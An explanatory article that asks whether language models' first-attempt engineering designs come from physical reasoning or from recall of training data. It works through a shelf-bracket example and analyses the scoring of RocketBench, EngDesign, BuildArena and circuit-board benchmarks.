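# Do language models' first engineering designs rest on physics or on recall of their training data?

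## What does it mean for a design to rest on physics or on recall?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces words likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Most people use them for writing, programming and answering questions, but engineers and researchers have also begun to ask them for physical designs. A user might ask for a rocket that climbs to 3,000 metres or a circuit that amplifies a signal, and the model replies with a complete list of parts and dimensions. The design is often workable on the first try, even when nobody trained the model for that kind of task.

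Some researchers take this as a sign that the models have absorbed physical principles from their training text. Others answer that a model can do a familiar task without those principles, by adapting designs from its training data. The disagreement matters most for unfamiliar tasks. A model that has learned the principles should cope fairly well with a load or material outside the usual range, but one that can only adapt known designs probably won't.

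### What the training text contains

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, which *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes as training a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that follows in the text, then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

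Suppose a training document is a worked example about a beam, and the next token is the final answer, the beam's depth in millimetres. A model could predict that token well either by having memorised the example or by calculating the depth. Pretraining rewards both equally, which is why people dispute whether a model's designs rest on recall or physics.

Companies that sell the strongest models say little about their training text, but some open projects describe theirs in detail. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on an open model, breaks down the model's 5.9 trillion training tokens: 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code from GitHub, 2.6% web pages with mathematics, and under 1% encyclopedias and papers in their original typesetting code. According to *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the open model SmolLM3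 drew about 80% of its text from the web and 12% from code, while Marin, another open model, drew about 93% from the web and 6% from code.

Those shares include a good deal of engineering. Kandpal and colleagues' collection of openly licensed sources includes a catalogue of more than 3,000 textbooks, Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums, and millions of US patents and patent applications going back to 1782. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) contains over 3 trillion tokens from PDF files on the web, typically long, dense documents such as reports, government papers and manuals. Manufacturers usually publish component data sheets as PDFs, so a collection like this probably holds many of them.

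Training data covers design files unevenly. Digital circuits are well represented because engineers write them as text in languages such as Verilog. *OpenRTLSet* (2026) reports finding about 81,000 open-source repositories that contain Verilog code. Circuit boards and machine parts are less well represented. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), which describes a very large collection of public code, lists the formats left out of it, including schematics and layouts from the circuit-board program KiCad, the Gerber files sent to board manufacturers, the G-code that controls cutting machines, and STL files of three-dimensional shapes. Olmo 3 takes its code from a filtered version of that collection. A model trained on such data gets many prose descriptions of machine parts but relatively few design files for them, which makes outright copying easier for a digital circuit than for a gearbox.

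Web text is also repetitive. After a first round of filtering, the Olmo 3 team had 38.7 billion web documents, of which 67% were exact duplicates. Removing these and the near-duplicates left 9.7 billion. But this kind of clean-up doesn't remove a stock design that thousands of people have each described in their own words, and that repetition would make a typical design easy to recall.

### First-attempt designs

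After pretraining, developers refine the model for particular uses in a stage called post-training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes two common methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on a specialised dataset, while reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

Either method can supply task-specific training, meaning training on the kind of design task under test rather than on general text and code. In computer-aided design (CAD), for example, the training set for *IndustryForge-27B* (2026) includes 17,000 examples that pair a description or picture of an object with a short program that builds the object's shape. Such training is sometimes unavoidable. *Text-to-CadQuery* (2025) points out that many earlier CAD systems used their own command formats, which were absent from pretraining data,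 so a model had to learn the format entirely from task data.

This distinction is harder to make for commercial models. Developers now aim at industrial design. *InCoder-32B* (2026), for example, describes a code model for industrial uses and a CAD environment that runs a generated script and compares the resulting solid with a reference. If someone says that nobody trained a commercial model to design a certain thing, it is safest to assume only that no such training is public.

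A first-attempt design is a complete design that a model proposes before it has seen any results from testing that design. The request may include a parts list, the scoring rule or even a sample design, and the model may write pages of reasoning before it answers.

Researchers mostly judge a design with a simulator, a program that computes how the design would behave physically. A rocket simulator, for example, calculates a rocket's flight from its motor, its fins and the wind. *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (2026) applies this method to particle physics, where language models propose instruments and physics simulations score them.

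Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, tested general-purpose models with a rocket simulator and took their viable first designs to suggest that they had "internalized fundamental physics and engineering principles". Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, rejects this kind of inference for physics problems, arguing that a model's accuracy cannot, even in principle, separate understanding of physics from earlier exposure to similar problems. The leading models were trained on enormous numbers of textbooks, exam problems and research papers, so a right answer might come from understanding or from exposure.

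### Three explanations and one bracket

There are three candidate explanations for a model's first design rather than two, because "physics" covers two different things. The model might recall a design (design recall), write out equations and calculate (explicit derivation), or use some internal grasp of how the object behaves without writing out any working (an implicit physical model).

A shelf bracket illustrates all three. The bracket is a steel arm that sticks straight out of a wall, made from flat bar 5 mm wide and set on edge. It carries a load of 300 newtons, about the weight of 30 kg, 200 mm from the wall. The designer has to choose the bar's depth, its height from top edge to bottom edge.

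Design recall means reproducing or adapting designs, typical proportions or rules of thumb met in training. The model answers 25 mm because 25 by 5 mm flat bar is a common stock size and looks about right for a household shelf. It uses the load and the reach only as cues to the sort of bracket. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, describes a similar use in early mechanical design, where the models can retrieve examples of comparable engineering cases.

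Recall comes in degrees. In the most literal case, the model copies a bracket from a tutorial, including its dimensions. In a looser case, it uses the tutorial's bracket as a template and lengthens the arm to fit a deeper shelf. In the loosest case, it applies a general rule of thumb that comes from no single source, such as "25 mm bar will do for books".

Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, distorts test results by letting the model copy answers. Developers can partly guard against it. IndustryForge-27B's developers, for instance, compared their CAD examples with every benchmark they planned to use and removed the matches. This kind of check catches a copied bracket but doesn't remove rules of thumb, and nobody would want it to, since they are ordinary engineering knowledge. A test can therefore be free of contamination and still be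 easy to pass by recall.

Explicit derivation means reaching a design by writing out physical equations and calculating with them. The load bends the arm, and the bending is worst at the wall. For a bar of rectangular section the greatest stress there is

$$\sigma = \frac{6FL}{bh^2}$$

where $F$ is the load, $L$ its distance from the wall, $b$ the width of the bar and $h$ its depth. Ordinary mild steel starts to bend permanently at around 250 newtons per square millimetre, so a cautious designer might allow 120. Solving for the depth gives

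$$h = \sqrt{\frac{6FL}{b\sigma}} = \sqrt{\frac{6 \times 300 \times 200}{5 \times 120}} \approx 24.5 \text{ mm}$$

and the designer rounds up to the nearest stock size, 25 mm.

The model learned this formula from its training text, so derivation also draws on memory. It counts as derivation because the model calculates the depth from the formula. Written equations don't guarantee this, since a model could recall 25 mm directly and add algebra that has no effect on its choice. In that case, changing a number halfway through the working would not change the answer.

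Deriving a bracket from a formula doesn't guarantee that it is good, either. The formula has no term for the screws, which may well fail before the steel does in a plaster wall. Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026) address this problem in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*. They argue that designs a language model generates directly may rest on implicit assumptions, and that different reasonable assumptions can change which designs come out as feasible or best. They therefore have the model first write down the physical relationships, constraints and objectives, which an engineer can inspect and correct before a conventional optimiser picks the design.

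An implicit physical model is an internal representation that predicts, without written calculation, how a system behaves when its parts or conditions change. For the bracket, it would predict that extra depth helps more than extra width. Strength grows with the square of depth and stiffness with the cube, so doubling the depth makes the bar four times as strong and eight times as stiff, while doubling the width only doubles each. A language model wouldn't need to store those exponents as symbols, just as most carpenters who lay a plank on edge to span a gap have never seen them.

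The definition does require the answer to change correctly when the request changes. If the load's distance is doubled to 400 mm, the bar needs to be about 35 mm deep. A model that had only learned "twice the reach, twice the depth" would give 50 mm. Keeping the 25 mm depth and doubling the width to 10 mm would also work, but it takes twice the steel per length of arm, while the deeper bar takes only 40% more. A language model with an implicit physical model should favour the deeper bar and give a depth near 35 mm, without writing out any algebra.

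There is no sharp line between an implicit physical model and recall. A language model could get the orientation right simply by remembering the advice "set the bar on edge". But a rule of thumb handles the cases that people wrote it for, whereas an implicit physical model should handle changes in load, reach, width and material together, in combinations that no document discusses. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) draws a similar contrast for physics explanations, which can sound like a textbook but derive from statistical correlations rather than from a causal model of physical laws. Answers drawn from a big enough stock of remembered rules would be hard to tell from those of an implicit model, and whether such a stock would amount to understanding is a separate dispute.

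### Why a working design leaves the question open

All three routes led to 25 mm. A simulator would give the bracket the same score each time, because the score depends on how the steel behaves and not on how the number was chosen.

Designs are in one way worse evidence than the exam-style problems Zhang has in mind. A physics problem usually has one right answer, but any bar 25 mm or deeper will hold this shelf, so a model that recalled 30 or 40 mm from a sturdier bracket would also pass. Asking for the lightest bracket that holds narrows the range, but this helps only partly because manufacturers chose the common sizes to suit common loads. Recall works well on ordinary tasks because engineers did the physics long ago and the results became standard.

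A failed design is also ambiguous evidence. A model may choose the right formula but make an arithmetic error, or get the bending right but fail to account for the screws. Neither mistake would show that the model hadn't learned the physics of a loaded bar.

A single design can also mix the routes. A model might take the overall shape of the bracket from memory, set the bar on edge because its internal representation favours depth, and then calculate how deep the bar should be. Whether that bracket rests on physics or on recall would then need a separate answer for the shape, the orientation and the depth. The mixture may also change with the task. The same model might give a remembered 25 mm for a bookshelf and use the bending formula only when the bracket has to hold an engine block.

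## What did the rocket-design experiment show?

Simonds's claim that language models have internalised physics rests on RocketBench, a test in which models design amateur rockets and a formula scores each simulated flight out of 100. RocketBench shows that the models could design a workable rocket, but it is much weaker evidence of how they did it, partly because of what the formula rewards and how much help the prompt gave.

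### The simulator and the two tasks

RocketBench uses RocketPy, a program that calculates a rocket's position and rotation moment by moment from launch to landing. It accounts for the fuel being used up, aerodynamic forces and the descent under parachutes. The program is fairly accurate, and its developers report that it predicted a peak of 461 metres for one student rocket, which reached 459, and 1,310 metres for another, which reached 1,320.

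A model describes its rocket by filling in 28 settings. It chooses one of seven commercial motors, picks materials from a list, and sets the dimensions of the body, nose cone, fins and tail. It also sizes the parachutes, sets the length, tilt and compass direction of the launch rail, and decides the mass and position of the payload. Simonds added a calculation of whether the rocket would break in flight, a price for each motor and material, and checks that reject impossible designs, such as a body narrower than its motor.

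The altitude task asks for a rocket that peaks at 3,048 metres (10,000 feet) in a wind of 5 metres per second. It imitates a category of the Spaceport America Cup, a contest for university teams. The score is

$$S = 50R_{\text{altitude}} + 10R_{\text{structure}} + 10R_{\text{drift}} + 15R_{\text{cost}} + 15R_{\text{speed}}$$

where each $R$ lies between 0 and 1. $R_{\text{altitude}}$ is 1 minus the miss as a fraction of the target, so a rocket that peaks 20% too high or too low gets 0.8. $R_{\text{structure}}$ is 1 if the rocket stays in one piece and 0 if it breaks. The other three fall steadily from 1 to 0: $R_{\text{drift}}$ as the landing point moves from the pad to 914 metres away, $R_{\text{cost}}$ as the price rises from nothing to 1,000 dollars, and $R_{\text{speed}}$ as the landing speed rises from nothing to 25 metres per second.

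The landing task sets a target on the ground 4,000 metres away in each of two perpendicular directions, or about 5.7 kilometres from the pad in a straight line. Accuracy earns up to 75 points, falling to nothing for a rocket that lands as far from the target as the pad is. An unbroken structure earns 15, low cost 5 and a gentle landing 5. (The formula printed in the paper gives structure only 5 points, but then no rocket could score above 90, and some did.)

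### The scores

Simonds tested four general-purpose models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and DeepSeek v3. For comparison, one person with several years' experience in university rocket contests did the same tasks through the same interface, with ten attempts.

The table shows three results for each model on each task. "First" is the average result of ten first-attempt designs. "Best of ten" is the best result from ten independent designs made with no feedback between them, a method called best-of-n sampling. "Revised" is the level the model reached by revising its design after receiving the results of earlier versions. For the human, "first" is a single attempt.

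| Designer | Altitude: first | Altitude: best of ten | Altitude: revised | Landing: first | Landing: best of ten | Landing: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 62.14 | 69.69 | 75.73 | 28.54 | 56.59 | about 69 |
| o1 | 60.57 | 68.3 | 68–69 | 31.21 | 60.11 | 71.78 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 57.36 | 63.28 | 66.71 | 29.29 | 50.68 | 40–45 |
| GPT-4o | 43.62 | 56.51 | up to 57 | 15.29 | little gain | below 23 |
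| Human | 44.27 | – | 76.57 | 46 | – | 91.60 |

On the altitude task, three of the four models averaged well above the human's first score of 44.27. The fourth, GPT-4o, averaged about 43.6, calculated from the best-of-ten score of 56.51 and the 12.89 gain over the average that Simonds reports.

The human overtook the models quickly, reaching 76.57 by the fifth attempt. Simonds gave Claude 3.7 and o1 30 rounds of revision to see whether they would catch up. Claude levelled off at around 75.73, less than a point below the human's best, and o1 at 67.7.

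On the landing task, the models' first attempts scored lower than the human's, which scored 46. By the fifth attempt the human had passed 90, almost 20 points above the best model score, o1's 71.78.

Simonds also argues that the models learned from feedback, because they reached higher scores by revising than by sampling ten independent designs. The comparison is uneven because the progress curves show the best of three runs for each model, so a peak on a ten-round curve may be the best of 30 designs. DeepSeek v3's results on the landing task also don't fit the claim, since it levelled off at 40 to 45 with feedback but reached 50.68 without it.

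Choosing the best of three runs matters less for the first designs. Claude's curve starts at 63.04 and o1's at 64.37, both a little above their ten-run averages, while DeepSeek's starts at 52.14, below its average. The averages are safer to use for first attempts, and they lead to much the same conclusion.

### How far off target could a score of 63 be?

Claude 3.7's first designs scored roughly 63, but a rocket can get that score without coming fairly close to the target of 3,048 metres. Simonds reports total scores and not altitudes, but the scoring formula limits how far off the altitude could have been. The arithmetic in the next few paragraphs is not in Simonds's paper.

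Half of the 100 points have nothing to do with altitude. A rocket that collected all 50 of them would need only 13 more to reach 63:

$$50R_{\text{altitude}} = 63 - 50 = 13, \qquad R_{\text{altitude}} = \frac{13}{50} = 0.26$$

An $R_{\text{altitude}}$ of 0.26 means the rocket missed its target altitude by 74%. It could have peaked at either about 790 metres or about 5,300 metres and still scored 63.

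No real design would get all 50 of the points for things other than altitude, because it would lose some for motor cost and landing speed. The cheapest motor on the list costs 65 dollars, which caps the cost score at about 14 out of 15. Landing at 5 metres per second, the prompt's limit for a safe landing, earns 12 out of 15. With full marks for structure and drift, that makes 46 points, so a rocket would need only 17 points for altitude to score 63, and it could miss the target height by as much as 66%. Claude's designs probably came much closer than this, since few rockets would score so well on everything except altitude, the main goal of the task. But a rocket could also score 63 if it reached exactly 3,048 metres, cost over 1,000 dollars, drifted far downwind and landed hard. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether Claude had a good grasp of how high a rocket will fly or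 designed a cheap rocket that landed safely.

Simonds writes that the models generally outperformed early human attempts, which is true of three of the four, but those attempts set a low bar. A 100-dollar rocket that climbed just 100 metres, drifted 100 metres in the wind and landed at 5 metres per second would miss the target altitude by 97%. It would still earn about 1.6 points for altitude, 10 for structure, 8.9 for drift, 13.5 for cost and 12 for landing speed. Its total of 46 would beat both the expert's first attempt and GPT-4o's average.

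The human baseline also came from only one expert. Simonds acknowledges this and describes the baseline as a practical reference point rather than a measure of peak human skill. The expert's first score may reflect unfamiliarity with the interface more than knowledge of rocketry, particularly since the same person scored 76.57 four attempts later. Other experts' first scores might have been very different.

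### What the prompt supplied

Simonds stresses that the models had no specialised training, but they did work from detailed prompts. The prompt for the altitude task runs to several pages. It lists each motor's size, mass, thrust, burn time, total impulse and price, and includes the scoring formula as program code and a complete example design in the required format. It ends with instructions to reason "like a rocket scientist", run sample calculations and make approximations before answering.

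The motor table makes explicit derivation fairly easy. Total impulse is the motor's thrust multiplied by the time it burns, and dividing it by the rocket's mass gives roughly the speed the rocket reaches. If there were no air, a rocket coasting up to 3,048 metres would need a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{2gh} = \sqrt{2 \times 9.81 \times 3048} \approx 245 \text{ m/s}$$

The K700W motor has an impulse of 2,249 newton-seconds, enough to bring about 9 kg to that speed. The larger M1670, at 6,024 newton-seconds, has enough for about 25 kg. Air resistance and gravity during the burn reduce both figures, so a designer would aim for a lighter rocket. School mechanics is therefore enough to rule out the smallest motor and the two largest.

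A model that chose its motor this way would be using physics only in the sense of applying a formula to numbers it had been given. Simonds seems to mean something stronger, and writes of the models' "engineering intuition" and of principles they have internalised, which sounds more like an implicit physical model. That is hard to establish when the models are asked for calculations, because a good design could have come from the written working. As with the bracket, the working might also have had no effect on the design, and Simonds doesn't report changing the numbers in the working to find out.

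Copying the example design, at least, would not have produced these scores. Its motor has about five times the impulse of the M1670 and costs 1,100 dollars, which earns no points for cost. The prompt includes a warning that the example is "not at all indicative" of a good answer. The example would mainly show a model the format and roughly what a rocket's parts look like.

### What the web supplied

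Much better designs were also available for a model to recall. RocketPy's beginner tutorial describes a complete rocket named Calisto, including its body radius, nose cone, four fins, tail and parachutes. Its motor, the Pro75M1670, is first in RocketBench's motor list, under the same name. The prompt's template has the same parachute sampling rate (105), lag (1.5 seconds) and noise values as the tutorial. The tutorial's sample output dates from March 2024, over a year before Simonds's paper.

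Calisto reaches 3,373 metres, about 11% above RocketBench's target. The altitude formula gives it 44.7 points, and its landing speed of 5.6 metres per second adds 11.7 (Simonds does not make this calculation either). It gets no points for drift because it lands 2.4 kilometres away. If it stays intact, it gets another 10 points, plus up to 7 for cost, depending on the price of its materials. Its total would then be between 66 and 74, higher than any model's ten-run average.

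This comparison is rough. The tutorial flight uses a different launch site and wind, and RocketBench calculates a rocket's mass from its materials and wall thickness, whereas the tutorial specifies it directly. Copying Calisto's numbers into the form therefore might not produce the same flight. The models' averages were also lower than 66, so they probably weren't reproducing Calisto faithfully. The comparison still shows that a recalled design, adapted only enough to fit the form, could in principle have matched the scores that Simonds attributes to physics.

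Improving on Calisto wouldn't take much insight. It flies too high, so it needs to be heavier, and the payload mass is one of the 28 settings. The tutorial includes a function that plots peak altitude against mass. A Calisto with enough ballast to peak at exactly 3,048 metres would score up to about 79, above the human's best.

Many public documents besides RocketPy's tutorial cover amateur rocketry, including the kind of rocket in the altitude task. *Design Constraints & Considerations*, a student team's public notes, covers the same category of the contest: 10,000 feet with a commercial motor. The Experimental Sounding Rocket Association's *Design, Test, & Evaluation Guide* (2024), written for the contest's teams, says a rocket should leave its rail at 30 metres per second or more. For stability, it also requires the centre of gravity in flight to be at least 1.5 body diameters ahead of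 the point where the air's sideways forces act. A model that could recall a few such rules and a typical set of fins would have a good chance of producing a rocket that flies straight, even without understanding aerodynamics.

None of this proves that the models relied on recall. Simonds doesn't publish the general models' individual designs, so readers can't compare them with Calisto and similar rockets. RocketBench also used ordinary Earth conditions throughout, where remembered sizes are more useful than they would be under, say, different gravity.

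### Does the landing task favour recall or physics?

The landing task looks like a better test because hobbyists almost never try to land a rocket several kilometres away. The US National Association of Rocketry's *High Power Rocket Safety Code* (2012) requires the launcher to point within 20 degrees of vertical and forbids flying rockets at targets or beyond the boundaries of the launch site. The Experimental Sounding Rocket Association sets the contest's launch angle at 84 degrees from the horizontal, give or take two. Most rockets described in a model's training text therefore fly nearly straight up.

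RocketBench's target calls for something different. Without air resistance, a rocket launched at speed $v$ and tilted by an angle $\theta$ from the vertical comes down at a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2 \sin 2\theta}{g}$$

Ignoring air resistance, a rocket travelling at 280 metres per second, close to Calisto's top speed, would need to tilt about 22 degrees to cover 5.7 kilometres, slightly more than the safety code permits. A faster rocket would need less tilt, but air resistance would increase the angle required.

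If the models were adapting remembered designs, they should have aimed too close to vertical and landed too near the pad. A cheap rocket that goes straight up and returns gently to its own pad scores about 23 on this task, all of it for structure, cost and landing speed. Claude 3.7, DeepSeek v3 and o1 scored only a little higher, averaging between 28 and 32, and GPT-4o scored lower, averaging 15.29. At first glance, the models seem to have lost most of their skill once the goal stopped resembling ordinary rocketry, as we would expect if they relied on recall.

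The scoring exaggerates the drop from about 60 points on the altitude task to about 30 on the landing task. An unambitious rocket gets about 46 points on the first and only about 23 on the second, so any designer who does slightly better than that on both will appear to do much worse at landing. This difference accounts for part of the drop, but not all of it.

The other explanation is that the landing task involves harder physics. A rocket that opens its main parachute at 3,000 metres and sinks at 5 metres per second stays in the air for ten minutes. In a wind of 5 metres per second it drifts 3 kilometres, more than half the distance to the target. The designer has to choose the motor, tilt, direction and parachutes together, and an error in any one of them can move the landing point by hundreds of metres. Simonds notes that small design changes sometimes altered the flight disproportionately.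 A model could account for all the relevant effects and still miss badly on its first try, before it had any result to correct from. Simonds interprets the low scores this way, as a limit on how well the models reason about complex problems.

The sampling results give some support to the view that the designs rest on physics. The best of o1's ten designs scored 60.11, so even if it earned every other point, the rocket must have landed within about 3 kilometres of the target. That puts it at least 2.6 kilometres from the pad, in roughly the right direction. Landing there takes a deliberate tilt or a lot of luck with the wind, and a model that only repeated hobby practice wouldn't often tilt a rocket that far.

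Even this doesn't require much knowledge of rockets. The form has boxes for the rail's tilt and compass direction, and the range formula above appears in countless school textbooks. A model could combine a standard rocket with a standard textbook problem and do about as well. To show whether the models did this, Simonds would have had to report where the rockets landed and what angles the models chose. If most of the rockets launched at 84 to 90 degrees, recall would be the better explanation. A sensible tilt with errors in the parachute drift would suggest that the models reasoned partly from physics.

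### Training a small model in the simulator

Simonds then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model with 7 billion weights, with the simulator's scores as the reward. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model produce a group of designs for the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

At the start of training, the small model's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.19 on the altitude task and 0.02 on the landing task, so general training alone had not enabled it to design rockets well. Its average rose to 0.76 on altitude after 50 training steps and to about 0.94 on landing after 84. Its best designs scored 79.98 on altitude and 95.6 on landing, beating the human and all four general models on both tasks. The best landing was within 12 metres of the target.

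At the end of training, the model's typical landing design scored about 94, above the human's best of 91.60, and its typical altitude design roughly equalled the human's best. Using the model's typical scores removes the advantage it has when its best design is chosen from several thousand and the human's from only ten.

This is an impressive engineering result, but it reveals little about first-attempt designs because the model was trained directly on this task. Simonds describes a standardised prompt containing the wind and the target. If those stayed the same throughout, the model could have done well by learning one good set of 28 values. Testing it on a different target, such as a peak of 2,000 metres, would show whether it had learned anything more general, but Simonds reports no such test.

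Trial and error in a simulator can produce working rockets without a language model. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Evolving Model Rockets* (Schrum and Crosby, 2025) used evolutionary search, which varies designs at random and keeps those that do well. A list of 11 numbers described each rocket's nose cone, body and fins, and each run tried about 11,000 rockets in OpenRocket, a simulator that supplied all the physics. A single run yielded thousands of designs that reached a wide range of altitudes.

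The rockets did less well in real flights than in simulation. Schrum and Crosby built and launched 12 of the rockets, and three spun out of control. Only five came within 10 metres of the predicted altitude, though the altitude measurements were crude and the builders had mounted the motors slightly differently than in the simulated design.

Simonds argues that general training mattered. The small model passed the human's level after about 3,000 simulated flights, and Simonds says conventional reinforcement learning would have needed orders of magnitude more because it starts from random guesses instead of some knowledge of engineering. That is plausible, and such a head start would be evidence of useful knowledge from pretraining. But Simonds didn't run an ordinary optimiser on RocketBench to check. Schrum and Crosby's 11,000 designs don't provide that comparison, because their program searched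 for thousands of different rockets rather than a single best one. A head start could also come from remembering sensible proportions just as well as from understanding forces.

### Newer models

The models that Simonds tested are now several generations old, and no one appears to have published a rerun of RocketBench on current ones. Its scores therefore don't show what models can do at the end of 2026.

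The closest recent evidence comes from Vals AI's *Time Horizon Index* (2026), which gives a model five days to run a space program in Kerbal Space Program, a rocket-building video game with fairly realistic orbital mechanics. The model designs its rockets in files and writes programs to fly them. Its score depends on how far it gets through 30 missions, starting with a landing on the game's moon. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.33% and GPT-6 Astra scored 90.50%, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.83% and 8.33%. Vals AI ran each model only once and has since fixed a software fault that may have slightly affected the earlier runs.

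Given these results, the plateau that Simonds found in 2025 probably doesn't describe current models. But the results don't directly measure first attempts, because the models could test and revise their rockets for days. The models also start with a parts catalogue and some reference rockets, and players have written about this game online for years, so recall is at least as serious a problem here as in RocketBench.

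Engineers who build rockets with language models have meanwhile moved the calculations to conventional programs. In *RocketSmith*, Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026) cite RocketBench's plateau as a reason to have the language model coordinate the work while conventional programs calculate stability, flight path and mass. They built and launched four rockets designed with their system. All four flew stably, two came back fit to fly again, and the altimeters recorded about 80% of the predicted altitude. *RocketAgent* (2026) divides the work similarly for the combustion chamber and nozzle of a liquid-fuelled engine. GPT-5.6 Sol plans the design and interprets results, while conventional programs search for the numerical values. A good design from either system is therefore poor evidence about the language model's own knowledge of physics, since other software did most of the physics calculations.

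## How good are first designs in other branches of engineering?

RocketBench covers only one kind of machine. A broader test from the same year, *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave 101 design tasks from nine fields of engineering to twelve models, including all four general-purpose models that Simonds used. On their first attempts, o1 met the requirements 29% of the time, Claude 3.7 23%, DeepSeek v3 18% and GPT-4o 16%. (DeepSeek v3 was not given the 23 tasks that include images.) The best of the twelve, OpenAI's o3, met them 34.38% of the time.

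### Nine fields of engineering

Graduate students and researchers wrote the tasks for this test, called EngDesign, and faculty experts reviewed them. In one kind of task, the model designs a controller that holds a stirred tank at a set temperature. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives the design as numbers or code. A simulator checks the design against the requirements, such as how quickly the temperature settles and how far it overshoots. Each model made three separate attempts at every task, so the pass rates are averages for first-attempt designs.

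The table shows the rates by field, rounded to whole numbers. "o3-high" and "o4-mini-high" are models set to reason for longer than usual.

| Field | Tasks | GPT-4o | o3 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 10 | 27% | 63% | 69% (o3-high) |
| Signal processing | 18 | 18% | 41% | 41% (o3) |
| Computer architecture | 5 | 20% | 40% | 40% (five models) |
| Control systems | 18 | 19% | 35% | 36% (DeepSeek-R1, text tasks only) |
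| Structures | 13 | 26% | 31% | 50% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Operating systems | 8 | 4% | 25% | 38% (o1, o4-mini-high) |
| Mechanical systems | 7 | 0% | 24% | 29% (o3-high) |
| Digital hardware | 17 | 10% | 21% | 47% (o4-mini-high) |
| Analog integrated circuits | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly half of these tasks have little to do with physics: 48 come from operating systems, computer architecture, digital hardware and signal processing, which mostly concern programs, logic and mathematics. In the other five fields, o3's results range from 63% in robotics to zero in analog circuits, where no model passed a single attempt. An analog integrated circuit, such as an amplifier on a chip, handles continuously varying voltages, and its designer has to size the transistors to meet requirements for gain, speed and power consumption at the same time. However, there were only five analog tasks, and the zeros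 could simply mean that those five were unusually hard.

The marking is also strict. RocketBench gave points for each partial success, but a design in EngDesign passes only if it meets every requirement. The tasks average 4.7 separately marked items. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each item right, it would pass about 35% of the tasks (0.8^4.7 ≈ 0.35), which is roughly o3's pass rate. This is only an illustration, since errors within a design aren't really independent, but it shows how a model could do much of the engineering correctly and still fail about two tasks in three.

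Guo and colleagues argue that simulators move evaluation away from "linguistic pattern matching" and towards checking whether a design works. They are right about the grading, since a fluent but useless answer gets no credit. But as with the shelf bracket, we can't tell from a pass how the model arrived at its design.

Models trained to reason at length before answering mostly did better, passing 20% to 34% of attempts, compared with 14% to 23% for ordinary chat models. Writing out calculations may account for some of the difference, but Claude 3.7 did slightly worse with extended reasoning (20%) than without it (23%).

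All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores don't show what current models can do. A rerun on newer models could also be unreliable, because Guo and colleagues published 67 of the tasks with their grading programs, and the models' training data may include them.

### Bridges, vehicles and rockets made of blocks

*BuildArena* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models arrange parts in space, a skill that designing controllers and signal filters doesn't require. The models had to build vehicles, bridges and rockets in Besiege, a video game in which players build machines from blocks and a physics engine determines how the machines behave. The tasks had three levels of difficulty, and each model attempted each task 64 times.

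A model plans its machine, drafts and reviews the design, then places the blocks one by one. A geometry program rejects impossible placements, such as two blocks in the same space, and returns an explanation of the error. The physics simulation runs only after the last block is placed. The design is therefore a first attempt in terms of performance, because the model has had no feedback on how the machine moves or carries a load.

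GPT-5 was the strongest model overall. The table gives its success rates, with the average number of blocks in brackets.

| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 78.1% (15) | 23.4% (54) | 26.6% (83) |
| Bridge | 85.9% (40) | 59.4% (80) | 10.9% (116) |
| Rocket | 95.3% (5) | 10.9% (8) | 17.2% (16) |

Other models did far worse on most of the tasks. Claude 4, for example, succeeded with 7.8% of the easy bridges and none of the hard ones.

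The vehicle results could be a sign of recall, but they have another possible explanation. The instructions for the easy level specify a four-wheeled vehicle, a very standard design. From the medium level on, the instructions no longer specify the kind of vehicle, and GPT-5's success rate falls by more than two thirds. The medium level also adds a cargo, so the model may have done worse because it no longer had the hint, or because it had trouble building something large enough for the load.

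Models with no successful bridges on a task averaged a load of exactly zero, so a failed bridge evidently counts as zero in the average. From this we can work out the average load that GPT-5's successful bridges carried, a calculation that Xia and colleagues don't make. They held about 378 of the game's units of weight over the narrowest gap and about 228 over the widest, which is a respectable load given how much wider the gap was. GPT-5 could evidently design a strong long bridge, but it rarely built one that stood up. I would expect a model with no grasp of loads to produce many long bridges that stood but were barely strong enough, though some of the bridges counted as zero may have been like that.

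The number of parts doesn't explain the failures either. GPT-5 built 40-block bridges that held 86% of the time, yet its medium-level rockets had only eight blocks and failed nine times in ten. At the easy level, the rocket engine only has to produce more thrust than its own weight. At the medium level, a whole craft has to leave the ground and reach a certain height, which it won't do if the thrust is off-centre. The game's rockets also run on heated water cannons, so the typical proportions of real rockets would be of little use to a model, although recall of other players' machines might help.

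### Circuit boards

Models succeeded earlier and more often with electronics. For *From Words to Wires* (2023), Jansen asked models to design complete devices built around Arduino, a family of small programmable boards. Models such as GPT-4 and Claude-V1 got between 60% and 96% of the devices right on one try, including the code. Hobbyists have published a huge number of Arduino projects, so these devices were also easy to recall.

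More recent tests involve circuit boards designed from individual components. The designer first draws a schematic, which shows which pins connect to which, and then a layout, which fixes where the components sit and how the copper tracks run between them. *pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the schematic stage on 20 tasks, from a two-part filter to a 34-part wireless motion logger. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, produced a correct schematic in 90% of single runs. The rate was 100% on the two easier levels, 91% on medium tasks and 72% on hard ones.

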